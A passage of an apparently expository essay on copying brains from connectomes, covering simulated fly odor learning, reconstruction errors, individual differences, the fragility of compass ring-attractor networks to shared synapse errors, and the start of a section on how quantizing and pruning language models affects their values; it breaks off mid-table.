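Minnick and colleagues trained flies at eleven learning rates, from very weak to very strong.

| Learning rate | Valence after training | Flies reaching the odor, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 1.41 | 20 |
| 0.00001 | 0.44 | 20 |
| 0.00003 | −0.21 | 0 |
| 0.0001 to 0.08 | −0.31 to −0.33 | 0 |

Counting arrivals doesn't detect the drop from 1.41 to 0.44, as the earlier comparison of these two flies showed. In the last row, the average strength of the synapses that can learn falls from 0.233 to 0.134 millivolts as the learning rate rises, but the valence hardly changes because the approach neurons that dopamine affects are already almost silent and the remaining output neurons keep firing as before. If the model could also strengthen synapses, the flies with the weakest synapses would presumably take longer to lose their aversion, even though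 their valence and behavior look the same now.

The result also depends on how Minnick and colleagues calculate valence and where they apply the dopamine. They calculate valence either as the balance described above or as the total number of spikes from all output neurons. They apply the dopamine either to every part of the mushroom body or only to the parts involved in learning aversions.

| Valence calculated from | Dopamine reaches | Valence after training | Flies reaching the odor, of 20 |
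|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all output neurons | Every part | 0.24 | 19 |
| Sum of all output neurons | Aversive parts only | 0.83 | 20 |
| Approach minus avoidance | Every part | 0.03 | 2 |
| Approach minus avoidance | Aversive parts only | −0.33 | 0 |

With the same connectome, the trained fly approaches the odor, walks past it or turns away from it. Experiments on living flies support the last row best, since they show that output neurons differ in the behavior they drive. Researchers could not have learned this from a wiring diagram alone.

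### Punishment without the odor

The network that learned this aversion responds to very different odors with mostly the same Kenyon cells, a serious fault that the trained flies' behavior does not reveal. Minnick and colleagues tested the network outside the body with two odors that activate entirely different glomeruli. With every synapse at its predicted sign and full strength, each odor activated 68 percent of the Kenyon cells, and 90 percent of the most active cells were the same for both.

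The problem starts in the model's antennal lobe, where 105 local neurons and the projection neurons excite each other. Once active, this loop sustains itself, so 67 percent of the Kenyon cells remain active even after the receptor neurons stop firing. In living flies, much of the excitation from these local neurons passes through electrical synapses, and inhibition between glomeruli outweighs excitation. The model has no electrical synapses and treats every chemical synapse of these local neurons as fully excitatory.

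Minnick and colleagues then reduced the strength of all synapses from these 105 cells.

| Strength of the synapses | Kenyon cells active | Overlap between the two odors' most active cells |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 68% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 76% |
| 0.25 | 15% | 61% |
| 0.15 | 6% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 3% | 24% |
| 0 | 2% | 41% |

The researchers had decided beforehand to use the largest value that left 3 to 15 percent of the cells active and an overlap of no more than half. That value was 0.15. They then trained flies with both networks, giving either the odor and dopamine together or dopamine alone.

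| Network | Training | Valence after training | Flies reaching the odor, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Odor and dopamine | −0.33 | 0 |
| Unchanged | Dopamine alone | −0.29 | 0 |
| Scaled to 0.15 | Odor and dopamine | −0.53 | 0 |
| Scaled to 0.15 | Dopamine alone | 1.38 | 20 |

In the unchanged network, punishment teaches the fly to avoid the odor even if the odor was never there, because the Kenyon cells fire all the time and dopamine can always weaken their active synapses. A researcher who ran only the experiment in the first row would have concluded that the copy learns as a fly does.

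The scaled network passes this test, but the test is easy in the body because the fly only has to detect an odor, not distinguish between odors. The simulated odor drives all the receptor neurons at once and activates 68 percent of the Kenyon cells even in the scaled network.

Minnick and colleagues tested different odors outside the body. When they weakened the synapses for one odor as strongly as the test allowed, the response to a second odor fell 19 to 28 percent as much as the response to the first if the odors shared at most one of their five glomeruli, and at least 86 percent as much if they shared two or more. Living flies also generalize more between odors that activate similar sets of Kenyon cells. In the unchanged network, both responses fell by the same amount regardless of how similar the odors were.

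Innate preferences have the same problem. *Hybrid neural networks in the mushroom body drive olfactory preference in Drosophila* reports that odors flies dislike without training mostly activate one group of glomeruli, while odors they like tend to activate another, and the two groups connect to the Kenyon cells differently. In the unchanged BANC network, the output neurons fired between 2,352 and 2,483 spikes for each of eight odors. A copy with such uniform responses has almost no basis for preferring one odor to another. With scaling, the responses ranged from 52 to 287 spikes, but Minnick and colleagues did not compare them with flies' actual preferences.

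### A neuron with the wrong sign

One likely cause is the APL neuron, which in the living fly inhibits Kenyon cells and so keeps most of them silent. The transmitter classifier predicted that both APL neurons, one on each side of the brain, release acetylcholine, so in the model they excite the Kenyon cells through 22,926 synapses. Biologists had already established that APL releases GABA.

Correcting the sign of the two APL cells lowered the share of active Kenyon cells only from 68 to 42 percent, still at least four times the share in the fly. Minnick and colleagues then used every transmitter identity that biologists had verified, which changed the sign of neurons with 1.5 percent of all synapses, and the share was again 42 percent. Silencing one of the APL cells gave 61 percent. Scaling the 105 local neurons has a much larger effect, even when the sign of the APL cells is still wrong.

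Minnick and colleagues left APL with the wrong sign in the scaled network because they wanted to test the connectome as it is. The error still interfered with learning for one test odor, where all the output came from a single output neuron that one of the APL cells was helping to excite. Weakening the Kenyon cell synapses did not change that neuron's response, so training could not change the network's response to the odor. The share of active Kenyon cells was within the fly's range, so measuring it would not have revealed this second error.

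### Learning about two odors

*Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* tests learning about one odor and then another, which the navigating fly never had to do. Asis used FlyWire and represented each odor by driving one class of receptor neurons for 300 milliseconds, and represented punishment by driving 12 dopamine neurons while the odor was present.

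After 30 pairings, the approach neurons' response to the punished odor fell from 11.3 to 0.3 hertz. Asis scored learning by subtracting the approach neurons' firing rate from the avoidance neurons' firing rate. This score rose by 11.05 hertz for the punished odor, but by only 1.43 for an odor presented without punishment and 0.56 for a third odor not used in training. When Asis punished the second odor instead, the pattern reversed. When the learning rule used the activity of randomly chosen Kenyon cells, the score for the punished odor rose by only 0.54, so the learning depends on which Kenyon cells the odor activates.

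The aversions also accumulated. Asis trained the brain on the first odor, paused, and then trained the same brain on the second. It learned the second aversion 85.5 percent as well as an untrained brain did and kept 88 percent of the first.

To get this far, Asis also had to repair the antennal lobe. Before the repair, the projection neurons activated by any two of eight odor channels overlapped by 96 percent on average. Asis reversed the sign of 44 excitatory local neurons, which reduced the overlap to 6 percent but left only 0.7 percent of the Kenyon cells active. Asis then made the synapses from projection neurons to Kenyon cells eight times as strong, which raised the active share to between 5.5 and 8.9 percent. With a factor of six instead of eight, the first aversion was about half as strong and the second about a quarter as strong.

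Minnick and colleagues solved the same problem by weakening 105 cells, and Asis mentions another programmer who reversed the sign of 151 cells in a model of a male fly. All three repairs separate the odors, but they could give different results for untested odors. The fault appeared in connectomes from three different flies, so more proofreading is unlikely to remove it.

Asis also tested whether a fly could lose an aversion and learn it again. The copied brain controlled a simulated body walking toward an odor, and punishment, delivered as dopamine after the odor, slowed it from 2.14 to about 0.2 millimeters per second. Asis then delivered the dopamine before the odor. With a learning rule that strengthens synapses in this case, as experiments on living flies suggest, the fly returned to about 97 percent of its original speed, and it unlearned and relearned the aversion in all four cycles.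 With a rule that only weakens synapses, it recovered to 0.95 millimeters per second the first time and never exceeded 0.32 again. The wiring was the same under both rules, so the copy's ability to unlearn an aversion depended on the rule the modeler wrote.

The model could not learn from reward. Sugar did not activate any of its 307 reward-related dopamine neurons, although another group that used stronger synapses had reported responses in most of them. In the punishment experiments, Asis supplied the dopamine signal directly, as did Minnick and colleagues. The experiments therefore show how a simulated fly can come to avoid an odor, but not whether its wiring would make it treat the right things as bad.

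### Conclusions that flipped with the synapse floor

Asis normally left out connections with fewer than five synapses, then repeated the tests with every connection included.

| Result | Floor of 5 | Floor of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the score for the punished odor | 10.96 Hz | 29.25 Hz |
| Change for the unpunished odor, relative to the punished one | 12% | 9% |
| Second aversion, relative to an untrained brain | 82% | 91% |
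| Change in the avoidance neurons' response to the punished odor | 0.1 Hz | 4.2 Hz |
| Loss of the first aversion while learning the second, relative to an equal pause | 2.3 times | 0.67 times |
| Share of the first aversion left at the end | 89% | 69% |

The floor does not affect whether the brain learns about the right odor or can learn about a second one, but it does affect two of the explanations. With the floor at five, the whole change comes from the approach neurons. With every connection included, the avoidance neurons also respond more strongly. Learning the second aversion weakens the first more than a pause does in one version, but less in the other.

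The second reversal is less reassuring than it sounds. The percentages imply that learning the second aversion weakened the first by about 0.9 hertz with a floor of five and about 3.7 hertz with a floor of one. At a floor of one, the new learning did less damage than the pause only because the loss during the pause grew even more, from about 0.4 to 5.5 hertz. These figures come from a single run at each floor. Still, anyone copying a particular animal would want to know whether new learning weakens an old preference, and here the answer depends on a setting that modelers choose mainly to remove false connections.

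### Why flies with the same genes differ

These simulations all start from one fly's wiring and test whether it can learn as flies do. To copy an individual, a map would also have to capture what makes its preferences different from other flies'. In *A neural correlate of individual odor preference in Drosophila*, Churgin, Lavrentovich and colleagues (2025) looked for these differences in flies with the same genes and upbringing. They let each fly choose for three minutes between two odors that flies dislike, then recorded activity in five of its glomeruli while it smelled a dozen odors.

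One pattern in the projection neurons' responses, mainly the difference between two glomeruli called DM2 and DC2, explained 15 percent of the variation in preference among 47 flies and 31 percent among another 22 tested later. For the two groups combined, the figure was 20 percent. The responses of the receptor neurons, one step earlier, explained only 3 percent among 35 flies, no better than chance. This suggests that the differences between flies arise at the synapses between the receptor neurons and the projection neurons.

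Churgin and colleagues therefore measured the density of Bruchpilot, a protein in the T-bars of the receptor neurons' synapses, in 53 other flies. This density explained 8.8 percent of the variation in preference. The evidence is weaker here because the link was not statistically significant in the 31 flies set aside to check it. If the link is real, electron microscope images could capture some of the difference, since they show T-bars.

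These percentages are low partly because the preference is unstable. How strongly flies preferred one odor explained only 12 percent of the variation in the same flies' preferences three hours later. Churgin and colleagues estimate that without this drift and the measurement noise, the projection neurons would explain 46 percent of the variation, with an uncertainty range of 6 to 90 percent.

The link is stronger in a visual behavior that changes less from day to day. Linneweber, Andriatsilavo and colleagues (2020) studied how directly flies walk back and forth between two black stripes they cannot reach, in *A neurodevelopmental origin of behavioral individuality in the Drosophila visual system*. The flies' dorsal cluster neurons, which are part of the visual system, connect differently on the left and right sides of the brain. Flies with greater asymmetry walked straighter, and across 103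 flies the asymmetry explained about 45 percent of the variation in how far they strayed from a straight path. Silencing the neurons removed the link, and creating asymmetry made flies walk straighter, so the wiring is a cause of the behavior.

### Individual differences compared with reconstruction errors

A good connectome should capture the visual difference. The number of dorsal cluster neurons ranges from 22 to 68, and the asymmetry depends on where whole axons end, which proofreaders can usually determine. The odor preference depends on a subtler difference in the strength of two glomeruli.

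To simulate the antennal lobe, Churgin and colleagues estimated how much the number of input synapses on a glomerulus's projection neurons differs from what its volume predicts. By their estimate, about two thirds of glomeruli have between 32 percent fewer and 46 percent more synapses than predicted (a standard deviation of 0.38 on a logarithmic scale). Varying synapse numbers this much produced differences between simulated flies that resembled those between real flies. The estimate comes from comparing glomeruli within a single fly, so it is only a rough guide to differences between flies.

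Independent errors have a much smaller effect. BANC has about 204,000 detected synapses from receptor neurons to projection neurons, or roughly 4,000 per glomerulus. If the detector missed each synapse independently 22 percent of the time, random variation would change a glomerulus's total by only about 1 percent.

Systematic errors can be much larger. Suppose a map contains half of the synapses in DM2 but only 40 percent of those in DC2. DM2 then looks 25 percent too strong relative to DC2, an error of 0.22 on the logarithmic scale. If each glomerulus naturally varies with a standard deviation of 0.38, the ratio of two has a standard deviation of 0.38 × √2 = 0.54. The error is about 0.4 of that, enough to move a fly from the middle of the population to about the 66th percentile. The copy could still smell and learn normally, but its preference would differ from the original fly's.

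A single choice test would probably not show whether the copy kept the original's preference, because the original's own preference changes so much in a few hours. Researchers would have to test both the original and the copy many times and compare the averages.

BANC's shortfall in Kenyon cell outputs is 1.7 on the same scale, more than four times the natural variation in the glomeruli. The comparison is loose because the synapses are different and a loss that affected all Kenyon cells equally would not favor one odor over another.

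Some individual differences look like reconstruction errors. *Driver lines for studying associative learning in Drosophila* reports examples from more than 6,000 imaged fly brains. One brain had two DPM neurons on the same side of the mushroom body, where flies normally have one. In another, a projection neuron's axon crossed to the wrong side of the brain. A proofreader comparing the two sides of a connectome could mistake the extra neuron for a split error, or the crossing axon for a merge error, and wrongly edit the map to match a typical fly.

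## Why some functions break at a one percent error and others survive large losses

Telling an unusual fly from a faulty map is just as hard for whole circuits. In *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, Yad and Nabila compared nine maps of the fly's compass, the circuit that tracks the direction the fly is facing. They also trained networks on these maps to remember a direction, and changing the strength of all connections by 1 percent spoiled the memory. Most predictions of the feeding model by Shiu and colleagues had survived a 30 percent change.

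### One compass, nine maps

The compass neurons form a ring near the center of the fly's brain, and each one is most active at a particular heading. The active neurons form a bump that moves around the ring as the fly turns. *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* (Noorman, Hulse and colleagues, 2024) explains how such a circuit can work. Neurons that prefer similar headings excite each other and neurons that prefer different headings inhibit each other, so the ring settles on a single bump. Other neurons push the bump along when the fly turns. If the fly stands still in darkness, the network has to sustain the bump on its own. A network that can hold a bump anywhere on the ring is called a ring attractor.

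Yad and Nabila extracted this circuit from the maps of four flies: the male CNS, the hemibrain, FlyWire and BANC. Each circuit has between 409 and 434 neurons. They added five variants, each changing only one step in the reconstruction of one of these flies. For each pair of cell types, they recorded how the synapses were distributed over the angle between the headings of the sending and receiving neurons. They defined the distance between two maps as the share of this distribution that would have to move to make the maps match, averaged over the pairs. This distance ignores differences in total synapse count.

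| What differs between the maps | Distance |
|---|---|
| Filtering of connections, same fly | 0.022 and 0.038 |
| Proofreading release, male CNS | 0.000 |
| Proofreading release, BANC | 0.104 |
| Synapse detector, FlyWire | 0.084 and 0.090 |
| The fly | 0.108 to 0.212 |

Running a different synapse detector on the same images changed the wiring map by 78 to 83 percent as much as the smallest difference between two flies. With other distance measures, the figure ranged from 56 to 115 percent. About a quarter of the connections that either detector found between the direction-tuned neurons appeared in only one of the two maps.

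These numbers do not measure how much real flies differ, because most of the maps also come from different laboratories using different methods. Only the male CNS and the hemibrain come from similar pipelines, and their distance is 0.117. Yad and Nabila could measure the effect of the detector in only one fly, and one of the two detectors is an older design. Still, before attributing a difference between two connectomes to the animals, researchers should check how much two reconstructions of one animal differ.

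### Holding a heading for forty steps

Yad and Nabila then trained 40 networks on the maps of the four flies. They kept the synapse counts and signs fixed but let training change the gains, which multiply all the outputs of a neuron or of a whole cell type. Each network received a heading for five steps and then had to remember it without further input. Thirty-six learned the task, and their error after 40 steps was between 0.3 and 1.6 degrees. Guessing would give an average error of 90 degrees.

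When Yad and Nabila made every connection 1 percent stronger or weaker, the error rose to between 10 and 28 degrees. A 2 percent change raised it to between 21 and 51 degrees. The networks trained on the male CNS also failed when the researchers restored weak connections that a filter had removed. This changed the map by a distance of only 0.022 but raised the error to between 13 and 74 degrees.

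A model with a single variable shows why. Suppose a group of neurons holds a signal x by exciting itself, and each step multiplies the signal by m:

x(t + 1) = m × x(t), so x(t) = mᵗ × x(0)

If the loop multiplies its signal by m = 1 at each step, the signal lasts forever. With m = 0.99, 0.99⁴⁰ = 67 percent of it is left after 40 steps, and with m = 1.01 it grows to 149 percent. A 1 percent error does little harm in one step, but the loop applies it 40 times. In the trained networks, the slowest-changing part of the activity had a median multiplier between 0.998 and 1.014, depending on the fly and the type of gain.

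We can think of a heading as two numbers, its north and east components. If both shrink by the same proportion, the bump fades but still points the same way, but if one shrinks more than the other, the heading changes. For a heading of 45 degrees, multiplying one component by 0.99 per step and leaving the other unchanged turns the remembered direction by 11 degrees after 40 steps. If the other component is multiplied by 1.01 per step, the direction turns by 21 degrees. The real networks are more complicated, but a slight imbalance is enough to cause errors of this size.

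The tolerable error also depends on how long the memory has to last. If each step multiplies the signal by m, and a copy may lose at most 5 percent of the signal in total, m can be 0.13 percent below 1 for a memory that lasts 40 steps, but only 0.013 percent below 1 for one that lasts 400.

This fine-tuning problem first came up in work on the circuit that holds the eyes still between movements. Seung (1996), in *How the brain keeps the eyes still*, proposed that this circuit has a line of stable states, one for each eye position, which requires precisely tuned feedback. Later, Seung compared such a system to a ball in a trough. If the bottom is perfectly level, the ball stays wherever it is put, but any slight slope makes it drift. Koulakov, Raghavachari and colleagues, in *Model for a robust neural integrator*, give the time the drift takes as

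τ ≈ τ_f / ε

where τ_f is the time constant of the feedback and ε is the error in its strength. With slow synapses of 100 milliseconds and a 1 percent error, the memory fades with a time constant of 10 seconds. Eyes drift more slowly than that, so Koulakov and colleagues conclude that a circuit of this kind would need synapses accurate to better than 1 percent.

Feedback magnifies errors even when the input continues. A group of neurons that receives a constant input of 1 and feeds back a fraction m of its own activity settles at an activity of 1/(1 − m).

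| Feedback (m) | Activity | With feedback 1% weaker | With feedback 1% stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.98 | 2.02 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.2 | 11.0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 50 | 10,000 |

A reflex in which signals mostly run forward from the sense organs to the muscles belongs near the top of this table, and a memory that must sustain itself belongs at the bottom. This distinction probably explains much of the difference in how much error the feeding response and the trained compass tolerate, although nobody has compared the two in one model.

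### Moving a trained network to another map

None of the trained networks worked on another fly's wiring, which is unsurprising for networks that fail after a 1 percent change. Yad and Nabila matched the neurons of two maps by their position on the ring and copied the trained values from one map to the other. The median errors were between 82 and 92 degrees, about as bad as guessing. Rescaling all the connections by the best common factor reduced the overall median only from 87 to 83 degrees, so the main problem was the pattern of connections rather than their total strength.

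The researchers then retrained only the cell types' gains, about 30 numbers, on the new map. For this experiment they used seven of the nine maps, with networks that had already learned to cope with some noise.

| Difference between the two maps | Error before refitting | Error after refitting | Transplants ending below 30° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, same fly | 45° | 8° | 92% |
| Synapse detector, same fly | 83° | 61° | 33% |
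| Different fly | 88° | 57° | 21% |

Refitting thirty gains can compensate for a different filter, but usually not for a different detector. After refitting, switching detectors did about as much harm as switching flies. The remaining error grew with the distance between the maps, regardless of what caused that distance.

Every map supported good networks when Yad and Nabila trained them on it from the start, so the failures do not mean that some maps are unsuitable for a compass. They also cite a study that turned each of the four connectomes into an exact ring attractor by rescaling a few cell types, with different scaling for each connectome. As with the visual models, many settings fit one wiring, and a setting that works on one map may be far from any that works on another. A team that tunes a model to a connectome and later improves the synapse detection should expect to tune the model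 again.

### Precision and robustness

Yad and Nabila could make the networks sturdier by training them with noise. At the highest noise level, the strength of all synapses varied together by about 3 percent from one update to the next, individual synapses varied by about 10 percent, and 5 percent of synapses dropped out.

| Noise during training | Error on its own map | Error with all connections 5% weaker |
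|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6° | 67° |
| Quarter | 7.9° | 46° |
| Half | 11.7° | 25° |
| Full | 21.4° | 22° |

With full noise, a 5 percent change has little effect, but the network is already off by 21 degrees before the change. If tolerance means staying close to the original, an imprecise original is easier to copy because it has less precision to lose. Copying an imprecise memory may therefore require a much less accurate scan than copying a precise one.

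Noise helped less with transplants to another fly. Between the male CNS and the hemibrain, the median error fell from 79 degrees to 53 at half noise and 58 at full noise. Transplants involving FlyWire or BANC stayed close to chance.

A similar trade-off appears in a simulation based on a worm. Churchland, de Palma Aristides and colleagues (2026), in *Determinants of hyperparameter robustness in connectome reservoir computing*, used the wiring of *C. elegans* as a fixed network of 297 units and trained only the layer that reads its activity. They scrambled the wiring in several ways and tested each version under 96 combinations of settings, such as input and feedback strength. Versions that performed better also tended to be more sensitive to the settings, while the worm's own wiring was among the less sensitive. These differences arose partly because the researchers rescaled every network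 to the same nominal feedback strength, which amplified the connections of some versions much more than others.

The evidence from the compass networks is limited, partly because the networks performed only one task, holding a heading without turning. They are rate networks, in which each neuron has a smoothly varying activity level instead of spikes, and they learned by an algorithm that flies do not use. Yad and Nabila registered the basic transplant test in advance, but the noise training, the refitting and the transfers between maps of the same fly were exploratory. In a pilot, networks with heavily shuffled wiring were as sensitive to a 1 percent change as networks with the real wiring. The sensitivity therefore seems to come from how trained networks solve the task, and a living fly may solve it differently.

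### Does the living compass have the same weakness?

The fly's compass drifts. Yad and Nabila analyzed recordings of compass neurons in 15 flies from *Multimodal cue integration and learning in a neural representation of head direction* (Basnak, Kutschireiter and colleagues, 2025). They measured how much the gap between the fly's actual heading and the bump of neural activity that represents it changed over 40 seconds. The typical change (root mean square) was about 130 degrees with a bright landmark and about 364 degrees, or about a full turn, in darkness. By then, the bump's position gives almost no information about the direction the fly is facing.

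Much of this drift may come from errors in tracking turns, because the flies were turning during parts of the recordings. When they weren't turning, the drift was not clearly larger in darkness than with the landmark. Noorman and colleagues found that when a fly stopped walking in the dark, the bump usually stayed close to where it was, sometimes for several seconds. So the fly's compass can hold a heading for seconds, but its error grows large within a minute if the fly keeps moving without landmarks. Yad and Nabila did not compare this drift with the drift in their networks, so we can't tell from the recordings how finely tuned the fly's synapses are.

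The circuit may not need fine tuning. Koulakov and colleagues built a memory from units that switch on at one level of input and off only at a lower level. Between these levels, a unit stays as it was. The memory is the number of units that are on, and it did not drift when the researchers changed the feedback by 8 percent in either direction. However, an input too weak to switch any unit does not change the memory. *Neural integrators for decision making*, which studies circuits that add up evidence, considers it favorable for such a circuit to lose some sensitivity in return for robustness.

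Park, Ságodi and Sokół (2023), in *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors*, propose a different compass model, which stores the heading in the relative timing of two pairs of oscillators. Its bump looks the same as a ring attractor's over short periods but does not depend on exact tuning. The evidence for a real attractor is stronger in rodents. Khona and Fiete (2021), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, review recordings in which activity returned to the ring after straying from it and the ring kept its shape during sleep.

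Even a true ring attractor keeps some of its function when it is slightly damaged. Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024) prove in *Back to the Continuous Attractor* that after a small enough change, a ring of slow-moving states remains close to the original ring and still attracts the activity around it. If the fastest drift along this ring is v, the average error after time t is at most v × t. A bump that drifts no faster than half a degree per second will be off by at most 5 degrees on average after 10 seconds.

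Over longer periods, the memory often collapses to a few values. When Ságodi and colleagues perturbed a ring of six neurons, between 2 and 12 resting points remained, half of them stable. With six evenly spaced stable headings, every remembered direction would end up at the nearest one, up to 30 degrees away. A copy damaged in this way could still remember roughly where it was going, but it couldn't distinguish north from slightly east of north.

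### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

In the one-variable model, the error changes all the feedback the same way. Errors that differ from synapse to synapse do much less harm. Suppose a neuron adds up N equally strong inputs, and the copy gets the strength of each one wrong by a random percentage with mean b and standard deviation σ. If the errors are independent, the sum is wrong by b on average, with a scatter of

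σ / √N

If a neuron sums 1,000 inputs with independent errors of 30 percent, the scatter in the sum is 30% / √1,000 = 0.95 percent. A shared error of 1 percent changes the sum by 1 percent. A map with independent errors of about 30 percent at every synapse can therefore drive the neuron as accurately as a map in which every synapse is off by 1 percent in the same direction.

Real errors usually lie between these extremes. If any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the scatter becomes

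σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

A correlation of only 0.01 raises the scatter in this example from 0.95 to 3.1 percent. Adding more inputs would hardly help, since the scatter would still be 3 percent with infinitely many.

Missing synapses cause a shared error even when the detector misses each one independently. If it has a 22 percent chance of missing each of 1,000 synapses, their sum is on average 22 percent too low, with a scatter of only 1.3 percentage points. Rescaling repairs this loss only if the loss rate is the same for every cell type, and in BANC the rate differs between types.

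Neurons that balance excitation against inhibition are more sensitive to errors. If a neuron has 1,000 excitatory and 900 inhibitory inputs, each of strength 1, its net input is 100. Making all the inputs 1 percent stronger raises the net input by 1 percent, but making only the excitatory ones 1 percent stronger raises it by 10 percent. Independent errors of 30 percent in each input would produce a scatter of 13 percent in the net input. An error specific to one transmitter, such as a detector missing more excitatory synapses than inhibitory ones, is therefore worse than an error of the same size in all the inputs.

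Yad and Nabila report a similar contrast in the compass from an earlier experiment. Moving 20 percent of the connections raised the error to 18.5 degrees when those connections ran in only one direction, but left it at 1.5 degrees when they were between neurons that connect both ways. The difference came from how much each change altered the total strength of the pathways. The circuit could lose a fifth of its original connections as long as those totals stayed about the same.

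### Redundancy, hubs and correction

The calculation for independent errors assumes that many inputs contribute equally. If one input supplies half of a neuron's total, a 30 percent error in that input changes the total by 15 percent, no matter how many other inputs there are. Hubs, the most highly connected neurons, cause the same problem for a whole network. The simulated fly tolerated random losses far better than the loss of its hubs.

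More neurons can help even against a shared error. Noorman and colleagues showed mathematically that as few as four neurons can form a perfect ring attractor if the excitation between them is exactly right. In larger rings, the range of excitation that keeps the drift below a chosen limit grows in proportion to the number of neurons. This result assumes perfectly even wiring, but the wiring in the maps is uneven, and the networks of Yad and Nabila failed at a 1 percent error despite having more than 400 neurons.

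Correction from outside can help more than either. Suppose the fly sees a landmark, and at each step the landmark pulls the remembered signal back toward its true value x* by a fraction k of the difference:

x(t + 1) = m × x(t) + k × (x* − x(t))

The signal then settles at k/(1 − m + k) of its true value. With m = 0.99 and k = 0.1, it stays at 91 percent indefinitely, whereas without the landmark it would fade to zero. The fly's compass gets this kind of correction from its senses. *Octopamine instructs head direction plasticity* describes how sensory signals reach the ring along one pathway and signals about the fly's own turns along another.

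A brain can also use such signals to repair the loop itself. MacNeil and Eliasmith (2011), in *Fine-Tuning and the Stability of Recurrent Neural Networks*, used 40 neurons to simulate the goldfish circuit that holds the eyes still. When the eyes drift, the animal makes a small corrective movement, whose direction indicates whether the feedback is too weak or too strong. A learning rule that uses only these corrections kept the circuit at least as stable as weights calculated in advance did. For circuits like the compass, *Continuous Bump Attractor Networks Require Explicit Error Coding for Gain Recalibration* argues that the brain needs an explicit error signal to do this.

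A copy that includes such a learning rule could repair some of its own reconstruction errors, but a copy with fixed synapses would keep them, even if the original brain would have corrected them within hours. A living animal's tolerance for small changes in its synapses is therefore not a safe guide to a copy's tolerance.

### Should brains tolerate what artificial networks tolerate?

Optimists about brain copying often point out that a trained artificial network usually keeps working after engineers delete many of its connections, store its weights at lower precision or add noise. Brains evolved to run on noisy, constantly changing tissue, so the optimists expect them to be at least as tolerant. They also expect larger nervous systems to depend less on any particular neuron. Each of a worm's 302 neurons may have its own job, but among a hundred thousand or a billion neurons, most should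 be interchangeable, and the overall pattern of connections should matter more.

Skeptics reply that compression produces mostly independent errors, while a missing biological mechanism changes the whole brain in one direction. They give the example of LSD, which has a typical dose of about 100 micrograms. If one microgram reaches the brain, that is about 2 × 10¹⁵ molecules, or between 2 and 20 per synapse. The drug changes no wiring, yet it greatly alters perception and thought for hours because it pushes all the cells with matching receptors the same way. A copy that left out a receptor or got its strength wrong everywhere might be similarly altered, and redundancy would not average out the error.

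Optimists reply that LSD already has a large effect on small groups of neurons in a dish, so it is not a tiny error that only becomes serious in a whole brain. Researchers could compare a simulated group of cells with a real one, notice the difference and correct it before building the whole copy. They think enough of these checks would remove the large shared errors, and the brain's natural tolerance would handle those that remain.

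That answer works only for the mechanisms someone thinks to test, under conditions in which they are active. A peptide that matters only when an animal is starving would not show up in tests of a well-fed one. Some functions also depend on very few cells, even in a large circuit. On each side of the fly's brain, for example, a single APL neuron inhibits about two thousand Kenyon cells.

The derivation above supports the optimists on independent errors in functions spread across many cells, while the compass networks support the skeptics on shared errors in functions that depend on feedback. The fly maps contain many shared errors, including missing synapses, wrong transmitters and absent electrical connections, so success with compressed AI models is weak evidence that a copied fly would keep its preferences.

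### Which kind of function a value resembles

Motivation is the first reason to compare values to the compass. Ságodi and colleagues cite studies that found approximate line attractors in the hypothalamus, a brain region that helps control drives. The position of the activity along one of these lines corresponds to how aggressive the animal is, and others encode an emotional state and the dynamics of mating in females. If the strength of a drive depends on self-sustaining activity, a small shared error could make the drive fade too soon or build up too far. One of the cited studies reports that the attractor needs neuropeptides, which the fly models leave out.

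However, values last much longer than these states. A drive that lasts for minutes can tolerate a little drift. If a value depended on the same mechanism for years without correction, its tolerance would be so small that ordinary wear in the brain would destroy it. People also wake from general anesthesia with the values they had before, which would be surprising if those values existed only as ongoing activity.

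Lasting preferences seem more likely to be stored in the connections, as the fly's learned aversions are. A connection copied 1 percent too weak stays 1 percent too weak, because nothing multiplies the error at every step. Choices also have a margin for error. In the untrained simulated fly, the approach neurons fired 103 spikes for every 50 from the avoidance neurons, so they could lose half of their spikes before the attraction disappeared. If approach led by only 52 to 50, losing 4 percent of the approach spikes would reverse the preference. An error that reduced both sides equally would not reverse the preference in either case.

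By this reasoning, a strong preference should survive much larger copying errors than a weak one, and the most dangerous errors should be those that affect only one of two competing drives. The fly's approach and avoidance neurons mostly use different transmitters, so a mistake about a single transmitter could have this effect. Similarly, a copy of a person who values both honesty and kindness might keep both values but settle close conflicts between them differently.

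Experiments on flies provide some direct evidence that a goal can be more robust than the internal compass used to pursue it. Weisman, Mohren and colleagues (2025), in *Drosophila maintain a consistent navigational goal angle for days to weeks*, had flies walk on a ball in front of a single bright bar that served as a distant landmark, like the sun. Many flies picked a direction and kept returning to it for a week or more. When the researchers suddenly moved the bar by 90 degrees, the flies turned to correct for it. After 12 hours in darkness, far longer than the compass can stay accurate without a visible landmark, they set off in the same direction as the day before.

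Some flies strayed from their preferred direction for half a day or longer, and at least one changed it substantially on the fifth day. Nobody knows yet how the fly stores this direction, so it could still depend on something a connectome does not show. A preferred direction is also much simpler than most of what people call values.

In darkness the same flies walked in circles. Their behavior the next morning showed that they still had the goal, but they could not follow it without the bar. A copy with an accurate goal and a compass that was 1 percent off could behave the same way, and someone who watched only its path would conclude that the goal was lost.

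## What compressing an AI model does to its values

Engineers often compress language models to run them on cheaper machines. They can give the original and the compressed copy the same thousands of questions, and they know exactly how much every weight changed. Nobody can put a fly and its copy through the same test after a brain scan, because the scan destroys the fly's brain. Most of the compression studies use open models with between half a billion and 72 billion weights, and the effects may differ in larger models.

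### Rounding and deleting weights

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits by rounding it to a point on a grid. Four bits allow 16 grid points, and eight bits allow 256. If the points are s apart, rounding changes a weight within the grid's range by at most s/2. A weight outside the range is moved to the nearest end of the grid, which may be much farther away. Engineers therefore usually give each small group of weights, often 64 or 128, its own grid, wide enough to include the largest weight in the group.

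Pruning sets some weights to zero, so the error in each deleted weight is its full original value. The other weights usually stay nearly unchanged. The table shows both methods applied to a neuron with four inputs, all equal to 1, whose output is the sum of its weights. The grid step is 0.1.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
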